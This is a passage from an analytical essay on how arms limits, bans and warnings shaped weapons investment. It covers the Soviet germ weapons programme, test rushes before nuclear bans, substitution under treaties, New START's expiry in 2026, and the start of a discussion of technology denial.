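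Reagan's interest in missile defence predated the freeze campaign. Boyer traces research on exotic missile defences to before 1972, when a treaty restricted such systems, and General Curtis LeMay had spoken in 1962 of energy weapons that would strike "with the speed of light". Martin Anderson, one of Reagan's advisers, dated Reagan's interest to a 1979 visit to the North American air defence headquarters, the year before Forsberg's campaign began.

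The freeze campaign more plausibly affected when Reagan announced the project and how he sold it. Boyer writes that the speech surprised even senior Pentagon strategists, so it probably didn't come out of a normal planning process. The speech also didn't stop the House of Representatives from passing a freeze resolution six weeks later, in May 1983.

Protest also pushed the same administration to at least offer arms control. In recollections quoted by History News Network, Reagan said that he proposed the zero option after thousands of Europeans marched against the planned American missiles. His counsellor Edwin Meese valued the offer partly because it defused antinuclear feeling and worked as a propaganda "counter-offensive". This fits Riveles's account that the administration expected Moscow to refuse. Reagan made the offer in November 1981, so he was responding to the marches in Europe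 rather than to the freeze movement's later successes at home.

Missile defence was a large item in the American military budget for several years, then shrank to a much less ambitious programme as the Cold War eased. The nuclear freeze movement may account for some of that money, because it gave Reagan a reason to promise the public a way out of the nuclear threat. But he wanted a missile shield anyway, and the public record doesn't show how much less he would have asked for without the movement.

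### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

The anthrax letters of 2001 led the US to spend much more on biodefence, meaning protection against germ weapons. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, which set aside $5.6 billion over ten years to buy vaccines and drugs.

Milton Leitenberg, an arms control scholar, argued in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005) that officials and commentators had greatly exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism. He thought terrorist groups had little of the skill such weapons required, and he noted that bioterrorism had killed far fewer people than natural disease. Supporters of biodefense spending replied that the 2001 anthrax letters had proved an attack was possible, that a better-planned one might kill far more people, and that new vaccines and laboratories would also help in natural epidemics.

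The letters are weaker evidence for the supporters' argument than they first appeared. The government scientist whom the FBI blamed worked at an army biodefence laboratory and had training and materials that al-Qaeda lacked. The Justice Department also suggested that he had hoped the alarm would bring in spending to rescue a struggling anthrax vaccine programme he worked on. He died before trial, so no court tested the case against him.

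The biodefence increase is also a poor test of the effect of warnings, because it followed a real attack that came within weeks of the hijackings of 11 September. Congress would very likely have voted more money even if every official had described the threat accurately. Leitenberg's criticism is relevant to the size of the increase and how long it lasted.

Vaccines and drugs do not threaten other states, but some biodefence research involves studying dangerous germs in secure laboratories. This can create a security dilemma if a foreign government suspects the work hides a weapons programme.

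## A ban the other side did not believe: Soviet biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began the largest biological weapons programme that any state has run. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told germ weapons scientists that the United States had a secret programme and that their own country therefore needed one.

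*Are you really in a race?* suggests that this was another mistaken race, over a "bioweapons gap". In Belfield's account, Moscow believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would cheat on the treaty. At least partly in response, it built the weapons that the treaty prohibited. If he is right, the ban did nothing to reassure the Soviet Union.

### The renunciation and the treaty

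On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The US government had concluded that the weapons had little military use. By 1972 it had destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and had begun converting former weapons buildings into cancer research laboratories.

Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in July 1969. Until then, diplomats had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed a separate treaty until 1971, then negotiated the final text with the United States. According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), the two governments removed a ban on research and a system of on-site inspections from the British draft.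 States signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. The Soviet government declared that it had no biological weapons.

Leitenberg dates the Central Committee's approval of a massive expansion to the very end of 1971, a little over three months before the signing. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision between 1969 and 1971 and describes a top-secret 1971 edict that ordered the creation of an organisation called Biopreparat. It also quotes a Russian institute director who dates the first decree to 1973. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) says that Moscow built Biopreparat from the mid-1970s. Most of these dates are compatible if the leadership decided in 1971 and spent the next few years issuing orders and putting up buildings.

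Biopreparat looked like a civilian organisation but answered to a directorate of the Soviet General Staff. According to presentation slides from CISSM (2013), Leitenberg's research centre at the University of Maryland, outsiders were told that its institutes did civilian research, which some of them did, and many employees were told that they were working on defence against germ weapons. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive. At the Vector institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance. One senior scientist doubted that anybody was really fooled.

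Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the programme, spread across Biopreparat and three ministries. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports five military facilities and nearly 50 others under civilian cover.

### Did Moscow think Nixon was lying?

Zilinskas considers distrust of Nixon's announcement an important factor in the Soviet decision. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that his visit was superficial. Soviet officials could also claim that the Americans had moved the work from military laboratories to companies and universities, which a tour of the closed laboratories could not disprove.

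But Petrovsky's visit came after the Central Committee had approved the expansion. The KGB briefings show what scientists heard, but they don't show whether the leaders believed it. According to the slides, the briefers never presented any evidence. Zilinskas himself thinks that the heads of the KGB and military intelligence (the GRU) must have known that the American programme was over. Leitenberg says that Soviet intelligence never found a secret American programme between 1971 and 1992.

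The top Soviet leaders may still have believed that the Americans had a germ programme. The GRU often exaggerated American strength to the General Staff, which used the figures to win money from the Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest political body. As late as May 1990, Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo about the Soviet germ programme. According to the CISSM slides, the memo claimed that the Americans had one as well. Hoffman concludes from the memo that Soviet officials lied to each other as well as to the world. Some of the distrust was therefore probably sincere, but officials who wanted the Soviet programme were sustaining that distrust.

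Fear of an American germ arsenal does not explain the Soviet weapons well. Leitenberg found that Soviet delivery systems could not reach the continental United States apart from Alaska, so the targets would have been in Europe and China. When Leitenberg and Zilinskas asked former weapons scientists whom the weapons were for, many named China, which had fought the Soviet Union on their border in 1969.

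### The double agents

American intelligence gave Moscow a reason to be suspicious. From the mid-1960s the FBI and the US Army used double agents, including the GRU officer Dmitri Polyakov, to mislead Soviet scientists about American research on chemical and biological weapons. After November 1969 they also passed on the false claim that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive germ programme. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asked whether American intelligence had been a little too clever.

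The timing fits, since the messages reached Moscow in the two years before it approved the expansion. However, Leitenberg found no mention of them in Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992, and none of the former officials and scientists he interviewed gave him reason to think they had mattered. He concludes that the messages did not affect the Soviet decision. The papers date from at least fifteen years after the decision, so the lack of any mention is only modest evidence. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the book Leitenberg wrote with Zilinskas, is less definite. It reports that the deception was "a horrendous mistake" that may have reinforced what the Soviets already believed.

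The messages were secret claims about what a rival was doing, not public warnings about germ weapons. If they had any effect, it would have been through the same fear that drove the missile gap.

### A weapon to pay for a science

The best-supported explanation for the expansion involves the chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, and he wanted money to catch up. He was well placed to ask because he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, aged about 36, and was soon one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers.

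In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum arguing that new biological techniques were vital to national defence and needed support on the scale of the nuclear programme. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. He had never read the memorandum, but friends in the Academy had described it to him. They also told him that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 appeal to Stalin for nuclear weapons. That date can hardly be right, because scientists discovered fission only at the end of 1938.

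The evidence for Ovchinnikov's general role goes beyond this one story. Zilinskas reports that nearly all the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov did more than anyone else to win political support for the programme. Several said he had no personal interest in weapons. He reportedly said that the Central Committee would never pay for ten new medicines, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support," though Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal.

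In Zilinskas's reconstruction, Ovchinnikov made his case for funding partly by warning that the Pentagon would probably use genetic engineering to make new germ weapons. If that is right, a warning about a dangerous technology did help to raise the money, but he gave it privately to his own government and wanted the spending that followed. The US Army's Chemical Warfare Service had used the danger of gas in much the same way, though it was far less successful at raising money.

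Ovchinnikov also needed an ally in the armed forces, and found one in General Yefim Smirnov, the army doctor who ran the existing germ programme. In the late 1960s Smirnov faced critics in the Defence Ministry who thought his programme achieved nothing and nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's renunciation may have strengthened these critics, since the Americans had publicly judged germ weapons of little use. This would be the opposite of what Ishii supposedly concluded from the Geneva Protocol. Smirnov could answer the critics by insisting that the American renunciation was a lie.

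Zilinskas supposes that two articles helped Smirnov make his case. The first, published in a US Army journal in 1970, discussed weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. Soviet officers were likely to take it as official policy, because such an article in the Soviet press would have needed approval from above. The second, by two retired Soviet generals, appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1977, too late to influence a decision made in 1971.

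### Forty years of earlier work

The Soviet army had been working on germ weapons since the 1920s. Its chemical agency, created in 1925, soon opened a small laboratory, and in 1928 a secret decree set up offensive and defensive programmes. The programme began in 1925 or 1928, depending on whether one counts from the laboratory or the decree.

By 1971 the Soviet Union had weapons, test sites and officers whose careers depended on the work. This history explains why it didn't stop when the United States did, but not why it expanded its programme so much. According to the slides, the Defence Ministry was unenthusiastic about the new direction and partly kept to its older methods. Everything in the Soviet stockpile in 1990 still came from those methods. Even without Ovchinnikov, Moscow would probably have broken the treaty, but with a smaller programme.

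The earlier programme also offers some evidence that a public warning can help a weapons programme. Leitenberg reports that after 1945 Soviet scientists benefited from two books by Theodor Rosebury, an American bacteriologist who had worked on germ weapons during the war. Rosebury wrote the second, *Peace or Pestilence* (1949), to warn the public against germ warfare. The books seem to have influenced how the Soviet Union planned to use its weapons. The Soviet programme was already two decades old, so the books didn't start it, and it benefited from Rosebury's expert knowledge rather than his alarm.

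The US government gave away more by accident, publishing technical details of its germ munitions in reports that Moscow apparently obtained and copied. Leitenberg adds that nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed work visible in the American programme before 1969. Much of what the Soviet Union imitated was therefore earlier American investment.

### The alarm over recombinant DNA

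In July 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might be dangerous. In February 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on safety rules, and the debate became widely known.

The Soviet programme set out to make weapons with the same techniques, but it does not support the backfire view, because the decisions behind it came before Berg's appeal. The Central Committee approved the expansion about two and a half years before the appeal, and even the latest date given for the first decree, 1973, is earlier. Moscow did issue an edict on biotechnology in 1974, but it concerned medicine, farming and industry.

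American progress and funding in genetics first caught the attention of Aleksandr Baev, a biologist whom the slides list as a co-author of the 1971 memorandum. He cited a paper by the American geneticist Jonathan Beckwith, published in *Nature* three days before Nixon's announcement, and news that Congress had granted $10 million for genetics from the 1971 budget.

The alarm might still have helped to enlarge the programme later, since further decrees followed in 1981 and 1985. The 1977 article by the two Soviet generals gives little support for this, because the evidence they cited of American work on "genetic weapons" came from US defence budget documents of 1963 and 1970, both from before the alarm.

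### What the ban changed

The Convention failed to prevent the Soviet programme, but there is little sign that it caused the programme. No published Soviet budgets show what Moscow would have spent without the treaty. The decision-making papers are still secret, and the scientists who have talked were not senior enough to know why the leaders agreed.

It may not have mattered much whether those leaders believed Nixon, because they had a reason to build either way, as in Norvia's game when the perceived danger is low. A Soviet leader who thought the Americans were cheating would have wanted to keep up, while one who thought they had stopped could have seen a chance to own a weapon that nobody else had or was prepared for. The CISSM slides list this chance of a unilateral advantage among the possible motives. In 1971 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, reportedly told the Politburo that communists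 would have to "string along with the capitalists for a while" but would continue massive military programmes, which would fit that motive.

The lack of inspection made this option more attractive. Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the programme secret as one of six factors behind the decision. Moscow dropped its opposition to the treaty the same year it approved the expansion, so it may have expected the treaty to restrain others without much affecting its own work.

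The ban did change how the Soviet Union ran the programme. Because the treaty had made the work illegal, Moscow classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons and hid much of it behind civilian institutes. Moscow also couldn't use the weapons as a deterrent while denying that it had them.

Later events suggest that inspection would have made a difference. In November 1986, according to the slides, the Politburo discussed destroying the germ stockpile because it expected a chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet facilities. Eleven years under a treaty without inspectors had not threatened the stockpile in this way. The military and Biopreparat won repeated delays, and Leitenberg believes destruction began only in late 1989. Research continued even then, so the prospect of inspection didn't end the programme.

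### The American side

The United States did not resume its offensive programme. For most of the 1970s this was easy, because American intelligence agencies knew very little about what the Soviet Union was doing. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak near a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk raised Western suspicions. The United States protested through diplomatic channels, and the Soviet government blamed tainted meat.

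American restraint continued after Pasechnik's defection removed most of the doubt about the Soviet programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the programme, but both men denied that it existed. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. American spending did not increase greatly until after the attacks of 2001, and the increase went to biodefence.

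The United States gave up biological weapons and did not return to them even after learning that the Soviet Union had cheated. But it had given up relatively little, because it doubted the weapons' military value and still had thousands of nuclear weapons. Its restraint is therefore weaker evidence of how it would treat a ban on something it badly wanted. In 2001, after six years of negotiation, it also rejected a draft agreement that would have added the inspections missing from the Biological Weapons Convention.

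## What states build before and around nuclear arms limits

The Soviet Union secretly broke the ban on germ weapons. States have mostly obeyed the limits on nuclear arms, but have often hurried to finish work before a limit took effect or spent more on whatever it didn't cover. A restriction can therefore lead to investment even if it changes nobody's opinion of the weapon or the rival.

States build before and around nuclear arms limits in three main ways. In anticipatory building, a state speeds up work to finish before a restriction takes effect. In compensation, a government promises opponents of a restriction new spending in return for their consent. In substitution, a state moves investment from what the restriction covers to what it does not cover.

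### Testing against the clock

Nuclear tests are a useful measure of what states build in anticipation of arms limits because yearly counts exist. The counts don't measure spending, since a small experiment counts as much as a huge explosion. The figures below come from the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997).

| Year | American tests | Soviet tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 18 | 9 |
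| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |
| 1963 | 47 | 0 |

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing at the end of October if the Soviet Union did too. American laboratories used the remaining weeks for an extra series of tests in Nevada. The two countries carried out 111 tests that year, more than twice as many as in 1957.

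Some of that increase would probably have happened anyway. The combined total grew from 27 to 48 between 1956 and 1957, and the same rate of growth would have produced about 85 tests in 1958. That leaves about 26 tests to attribute to the rush. But one year's growth is weak evidence of a trend, and governments had been discussing a test ban for several years, so they may have rushed some of the 1957 tests too.

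The moratorium collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Soviets set off 59 devices by the end of the year, which they could hardly have done without preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed two weeks later, and in 1962 each country carried out more tests than in any other year. The rush of tests before the moratorium and the burst after it nearly made up for the pause. Together the two countries averaged 45 tests a year from 1958 to 1961, almost the same as the 48 they carried out in 1957.

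France and China also tested before a deadline. Negotiations on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which prohibits all nuclear explosions, began in 1994. France had stopped testing in April 1992, but in June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced a final series. France carried out five tests that year and one more on 27 January 1996. China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996, compared with seven tests in total over the previous nine years. China's last test was on 29 July 1996, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The treaty opened for signature eight weeks later, and both countries signed it that day.

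These rushes were small. France's final series had six tests, fewer than it conducted in any single year from 1977 to 1989. The series drew protests around the world, and France hasn't tested since. Even if France would not have agreed to the ban without the final series, the ban still greatly reduced French testing.

### Did the test ban hasten India's bomb?

India tested a nuclear device in 1974 and then waited 24 years before testing again, on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan tested on 28 and 30 May.

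Some analysts argue that the CTBT hastened the Indian tests. The treaty cannot take effect until India and certain other named states ratify it. Indian officials expected growing pressure to sign, and signing would have left India relying on a design it had tested once, decades earlier. India had prepared to test in 1995, during the negotiations, but held back after the United States detected the preparations and objected.

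India never signed the treaty, though, so it faced no legal deadline. France and China finished testing before they signed, whereas India tested almost 20 months after the treaty opened for signature. Indian governments had been under the same pressure throughout those months without testing.

The change of government in March 1998 explains the timing better. The Bharatiya Janata Party, a Hindu nationalist party that had long wanted India to have nuclear weapons, came to power and ordered the tests within weeks. Pakistan's test of a new missile in April gave the government another argument, but the party had already promised voters its nuclear policy. The new prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, justified the tests to President Clinton by pointing to China's nuclear weapons and the help China had given Pakistan.

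The treaty probably made Indian officials in several parties feel they had little time left to test, and so kept the option ready for a government willing to use it. The evidence doesn't show that India would not have tested without the treaty.

### Fallout and the move underground

The 1963 test ban owed more to public fear than most arms agreements do. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Researchers later found strontium-90 from the tests in children's teeth. President Kennedy spoke of children with leukaemia and bone cancer when he presented the treaty on television in July 1963, and said their numbers should not be treated as a mere statistic.

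Fear of war also mattered, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, credits the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 with speeding up the talks. Public anxiety about fallout was already several years old by then, so the crisis better explains why governments agreed in 1963. The treaty's terms had more to do with fallout. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal because Washington and Moscow couldn't agree on the inspections needed to tell them from earthquakes.

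The United States and the Soviet Union did not rush to test nuclear weapons in the months before the treaty, and the Soviet Union did not test at all in 1963. Negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks, which may have left little time for a rush. Both countries had also just completed large atmospheric test series in 1962, so they had less reason to hurry.

After 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union carried out no tests in the atmosphere but 1,177 underground, about two-thirds of all the nuclear tests they ever conducted. From 1964 to 1970 the United States averaged 45 tests a year, nearly twice its average from 1951 to 1958.

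The American move to underground testing began before the treaty, so the treaty didn't cause all of it. In 1962, 57 of the 96 American tests were already underground. The Soviet Union is a clearer example of substitution. It had carried out only two underground tests by the end of 1963, then averaged about 16 a year until 1970.

The treaty was still largely a success for people who had campaigned against fallout. Some underground tests leaked radioactive material, but far less of it reached the air. France and China did not sign, and together they carried out another 69 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. The treaty achieved very little for people who had hoped to stop the development of new weapons. Campaigners had made people fear fallout rather than the bomb itself, and governments could reduce the fallout while continuing to improve the bomb.

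### What opponents get in return

In the United States, a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, so a minority can demand concessions in exchange for its votes. In 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff made their support for the test ban depend on four safeguards, all of which Kennedy accepted. The government would run an extensive programme of underground tests, maintain strong weapons laboratories, stay ready to resume atmospheric testing quickly, and improve its ability to detect foreign tests.

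The demand for readiness to resume testing arose because the Soviet Union had been prepared to do so in 1961 and the United States had not. The promise of underground testing also made it official policy to replace the banned tests with underground ones. Without that promise, a partial ban might have gradually reduced the laboratories' work, as some supporters of the treaty hoped.

It's less clear that the safeguards increased total spending on the weapons. Without a treaty, the laboratories would presumably have continued testing in the atmosphere as well as underground, and the United States never again conducted as many tests in a year as it did in 1962. The safeguards may have mainly prevented a fall in spending that the treaty would otherwise have caused.

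A similar bargain preceded New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning long-range ones ready for use, and to 700 deployed missiles and bombers to carry them. Figures reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine for February 2011, when the treaty took effect, show that it demanded far more of one side:

| | United States | Russia | Limit |
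|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed warheads | 1,800 | 1,537 | 1,550 |
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 882 | 521 | 700 |

Under the treaty, the United States had to remove 250 warheads from service, while Russia was already below both limits and could have added 179 missiles and bombers. Republican senators led by Jon Kyl wanted something in return for their support, so the Obama administration promised to spend more on the weapons laboratories and factories and to replace the country's ageing nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers. The Senate approved the treaty, but Kyl still voted against it.

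The spending has continued since the treaty ended. The War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, requested $71.4 billion for nuclear forces in the 2027 financial year. Not all of this money can be attributed to the 2010 bargain, because the old weapons were wearing out. Senator Angus King, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the Pentagon's High-Stakes Nuclear Overhaul*, said the country should probably have been replacing parts of the force over the previous 30 years. The expected cost of Sentinel, the new land-based missile, has also risen from $78 billion to more than $141 billion, an increase that was not part of the bargain.

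Compensation probably made the programme harder to cancel. A Democratic president who had campaigned for a world without nuclear weapons had committed to rebuilding the whole force, so neither party had much reason to oppose it later.

### Cruisers and extra warheads

The best-known early example of substitution concerns warships. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship and aircraft carrier fleets of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. It also set a maximum size for each cruiser, a smaller and faster warship, but did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have. All five countries then built cruisers close to the maximum size, which became the standard because no admiral wanted a ship weaker than the ones it might meet.

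Navies would have needed some new cruisers anyway. Britain had long trade routes to protect, and the American fleet had few modern cruisers. The treaty also stopped an expensive battleship race, and its members scrapped ships already under construction. Cruisers probably replaced only part of that spending. In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in London to limit cruisers too, which shows that negotiators can close such a gap later if the states still want a limit.

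In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of underground silos and submarine tubes they had for launching long-range missiles, but they didn't limit how many warheads each missile carried. A country could therefore add warheads without adding launchers by using missiles that carry several warheads, each able to hit a different target. The American Minuteman III can carry three, so 400 of them could carry 1,200.

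The United States began deploying missiles with multiple warheads in 1970, before the freeze, partly to overwhelm future Soviet missile defences. A companion treaty to the freeze restricted those defences in 1972, which removed much of the reason for the extra warheads, but the United States kept adding them. The Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. Because the freeze allowed both sides to keep adding warheads, doing so became the obvious way to compete.

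Multiple warheads also worsened the security dilemma. If one missile can destroy three enemy missiles in their silos, whoever fires first gains an advantage, and each side has more reason to fear a surprise attack. People had wanted the limit because they feared nuclear war, but it left room for weapons that added to that fear. Krepon counts these missiles, and the "window of vulnerability" they seemed to open, among the successive waves of American nuclear anxiety.

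### The fall from 70,000 warheads

The world's stockpile of nuclear warheads has fallen by more than 80% since the mid-1980s. It should not have fallen that much if arms limits only moved spending around. NTI, an American non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks, puts the stockpile at 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s. The Federation of American Scientists, whose figures appear in Mail.ru's *США раскрыли данные о своем ядерном арсенале*, counted about 12,300 at the start of 2026, including retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

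*New START on the Brink* (Liang and Kimball, 2026) credits agreements between Washington and Moscow for the reductions in the two countries' arsenals. In Krepon's account, though, diplomacy made more headway than the arms race only as the Soviet Union approached collapse. The treaties also never counted many of the weapons in the stockpile. The main agreements limited missiles, bombers and deployed warheads, but didn't require either country to dismantle the warheads it removed. Governments destroyed tens of thousands of these warheads largely because they no longer expected the war they had built them for.

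The agreements still gave each side evidence that the other was disarming and made it harder for a later government to reverse the cuts, which better relations alone might not have done.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is the strongest counterexample to substitution. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, it eliminated an entire category of American and Soviet missiles. Its terms went further than Reagan's zero option of 1981. The treaty covered these land-based missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads and allowed inspectors to watch their destruction, so neither side could easily keep a slightly different version. It didn't cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile.

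In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet measures the following month. The two largest nuclear powers cut their forces because both governments feared that the Soviet Union might break up and lose control of some of its weapons.

Bush announced the 1991 withdrawals without advance notice, so the armed forces had no time to build or test before a deadline. He also avoided bargaining with opponents because he didn't need the Senate's consent. But the withdrawals had no inspection system. Thirty-five years later, Russia's larger number of short-range weapons is one of Washington's main complaints about the arms control it inherited.

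New START had better inspection, but gave the two countries seven years to comply. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Data Shows Detail About Final Phase of US New START Treaty* reports that the United States shut down 56 missile tubes on its submarines, starting only after September 2016, more than five years into the treaty. The long period didn't produce a building rush, but it let the United States keep the tubes until close to the deadline, and the shutdowns were reversible.

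### After New START

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year, and President Trump had called that a good idea. The offer included no verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* that Washington never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Trump called for a new and better one instead.

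American officials argued against an extension on grounds of both verification and scope. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), said Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023 after violating its terms for years. Inspections had also stopped. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, complained that the treaty had never covered Russia's short-range weapons. He said Russia's lead in these weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". He also wanted a future agreement to deal with China's growing arsenal.

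China refused to join negotiations at that stage and insisted that the two largest nuclear powers make cuts first. A limit on two states can leave a third free to catch up. If the United States added warheads to match Russia and China together, Russia would have a reason to add more.

The United States and Russia can expand their deployed arsenals quickly because New START limited deployed warheads but not stored ones. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that the American stockpile has about 3,700 warheads, of which about 1,770 are deployed. The 400 deployed Minuteman III missiles carry one warhead each to comply with the treaty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Ready to Deploy More Nukes Once Arms Control Treaty Ends*. Loading three warheads on each missile would in principle add 800. Submarine missile tubes that are out of service could also be reactivated,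 according to TRT World. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its deployed missiles and bombers.

Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned the Senate that Russia could win such a race if the United States ignored Putin's offer and started to expand its nuclear forces. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said on 11 February that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. This is the assurance game again, but without inspectors to confirm that the other side is complying. According to an assessment quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024, while the treaty was still in force.

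Spending on nuclear weapons was already rising before the treaty ended. The American budget request for 2027 includes $16.2 billion for a new class of submarine that was in production while the treaty applied. Britain, France and the United States have all decided to enlarge their arsenals. The Bulletin attributes increased defence spending and new nuclear programmes in Europe and the United States partly to Russia's modernisation and its repeated nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Those threats were public warnings about nuclear weapons, and they did contribute to investment, but they did not come from people who wanted fewer of the weapons.

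By August, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), Washington and Moscow were not holding talks on replacing the treaty, and a source told the newspaper that Russia saw no point in making further proposals. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to start a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement included no steps towards limiting arsenals. In his own statement, Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it would negotiate. But that morning Trump had told Fox News that when he asked China to stop building, it asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons in return.

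## Denying a technology to other states: nuclear exports, AI chips and AI models

Arms limits require a government to give up something of its own. Many governments prefer denial, which means withholding a technology, its parts or access to it from other states. CISSM (2023) describes four approaches governments have used to control dangerous technology. Three deny information, materials or products to dangerous states and groups, and the fourth uses cooperation to reduce demand.

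Denying a technology to a rival state makes the technology more expensive for that state and delays its progress. The rival also learns that the supplier considers the technology important, and has a reason to fund a domestic substitute that it didn't need while it could import.

Suppose Norvia imports computer chips. The chips are worth 30 million crowns a year to Norvia and cost 10 million, so it gains 20 million a year. It could build its own factory for 30 million, but construction would take five years and the chips would then cost 14 million a year to make. The table gives Norvia's total gain over ten years.

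| Million crowns | Supply continues | Supply ends after year 5 | Supply ends now |
|---|---|---|---|
| No factory | 200 | 100 | 0 |
| Factory started now | 170 | 150 | 50 |

While supply is secure, building the factory would waste 30 million. If the supplier cuts Norvia off now, Norvia builds the factory, because a gain of 50 million is better than none. The denial has then cost Norvia three-quarters of its gain and caused an investment it would not otherwise have made. Officials who wanted to hurt Norvia could call the policy a success even as critics who wanted less chipmaking there called it a failure.

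Even the possibility of denial can lead a state to invest in a substitute. If Norvia thinks the supplier is more than 37.5% likely to cut it off after year five, it does best to start building the factory now, while it can still import chips. But this holds only if the factory is cheap enough. If it cost 90 million, Norvia would lose 10 million by building it even after an immediate cut-off, so it would do without chips.

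### The supplier rules after India's test

India's 1974 nuclear test showed exporters that their sales could lead to a bomb. As Isabelle Anstey recounts, India used material legally imported from Canada and the United States, supposedly for civilian nuclear energy. The United States and six other leading suppliers then met secretly in London to agree on rules for sensitive exports, and their group became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

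According to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the conditions on sales came to include a ban on explosive uses, protection against theft, and restrictions on enriching uranium, reprocessing used fuel and passing the goods on. After learning in 1991 that Iraq had used dual-use goods in a secret weapons programme, the suppliers extended the controls to more of these goods. From 1995 they required buyers without nuclear weapons to accept international inspection of all their nuclear activities. In 2008 they exempted India, which had never joined the NPT and whose test had led to the rules.

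The rules seem to have made foreign help harder to get. In *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019), Eliza Gheorghe tries to explain why states seeking the bomb found foreign support more easily early in the Cold War than later. She expects suppliers to pose the greatest risk when several great powers compete.

Lisa Langdon Koch credits nuclear export controls with slowing the spread of the bomb. Her *Frustration and Delay* (2019) is about the secondary effects of such controls. A delayed state can still spend more, as in Norvia's case, because developing the technology itself may cost more and take longer.

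### Pakistan's change of route

A state can get the explosive material for a nuclear bomb by enriching uranium or by reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. Pakistan pursued both. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* suggests that Pakistan may have concentrated on enrichment after the United States pressed other countries not to help it with reprocessing.

The dates fit this explanation but don't prove it. France agreed in 1976 to supply a reprocessing plant and withdrew in 1978 under American pressure. By then the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan had been running an enrichment laboratory in Pakistan for about two years, so the French withdrawal can't have prompted the enrichment work. Earlier American pressure might have, if it convinced Pakistan that France would eventually back out.

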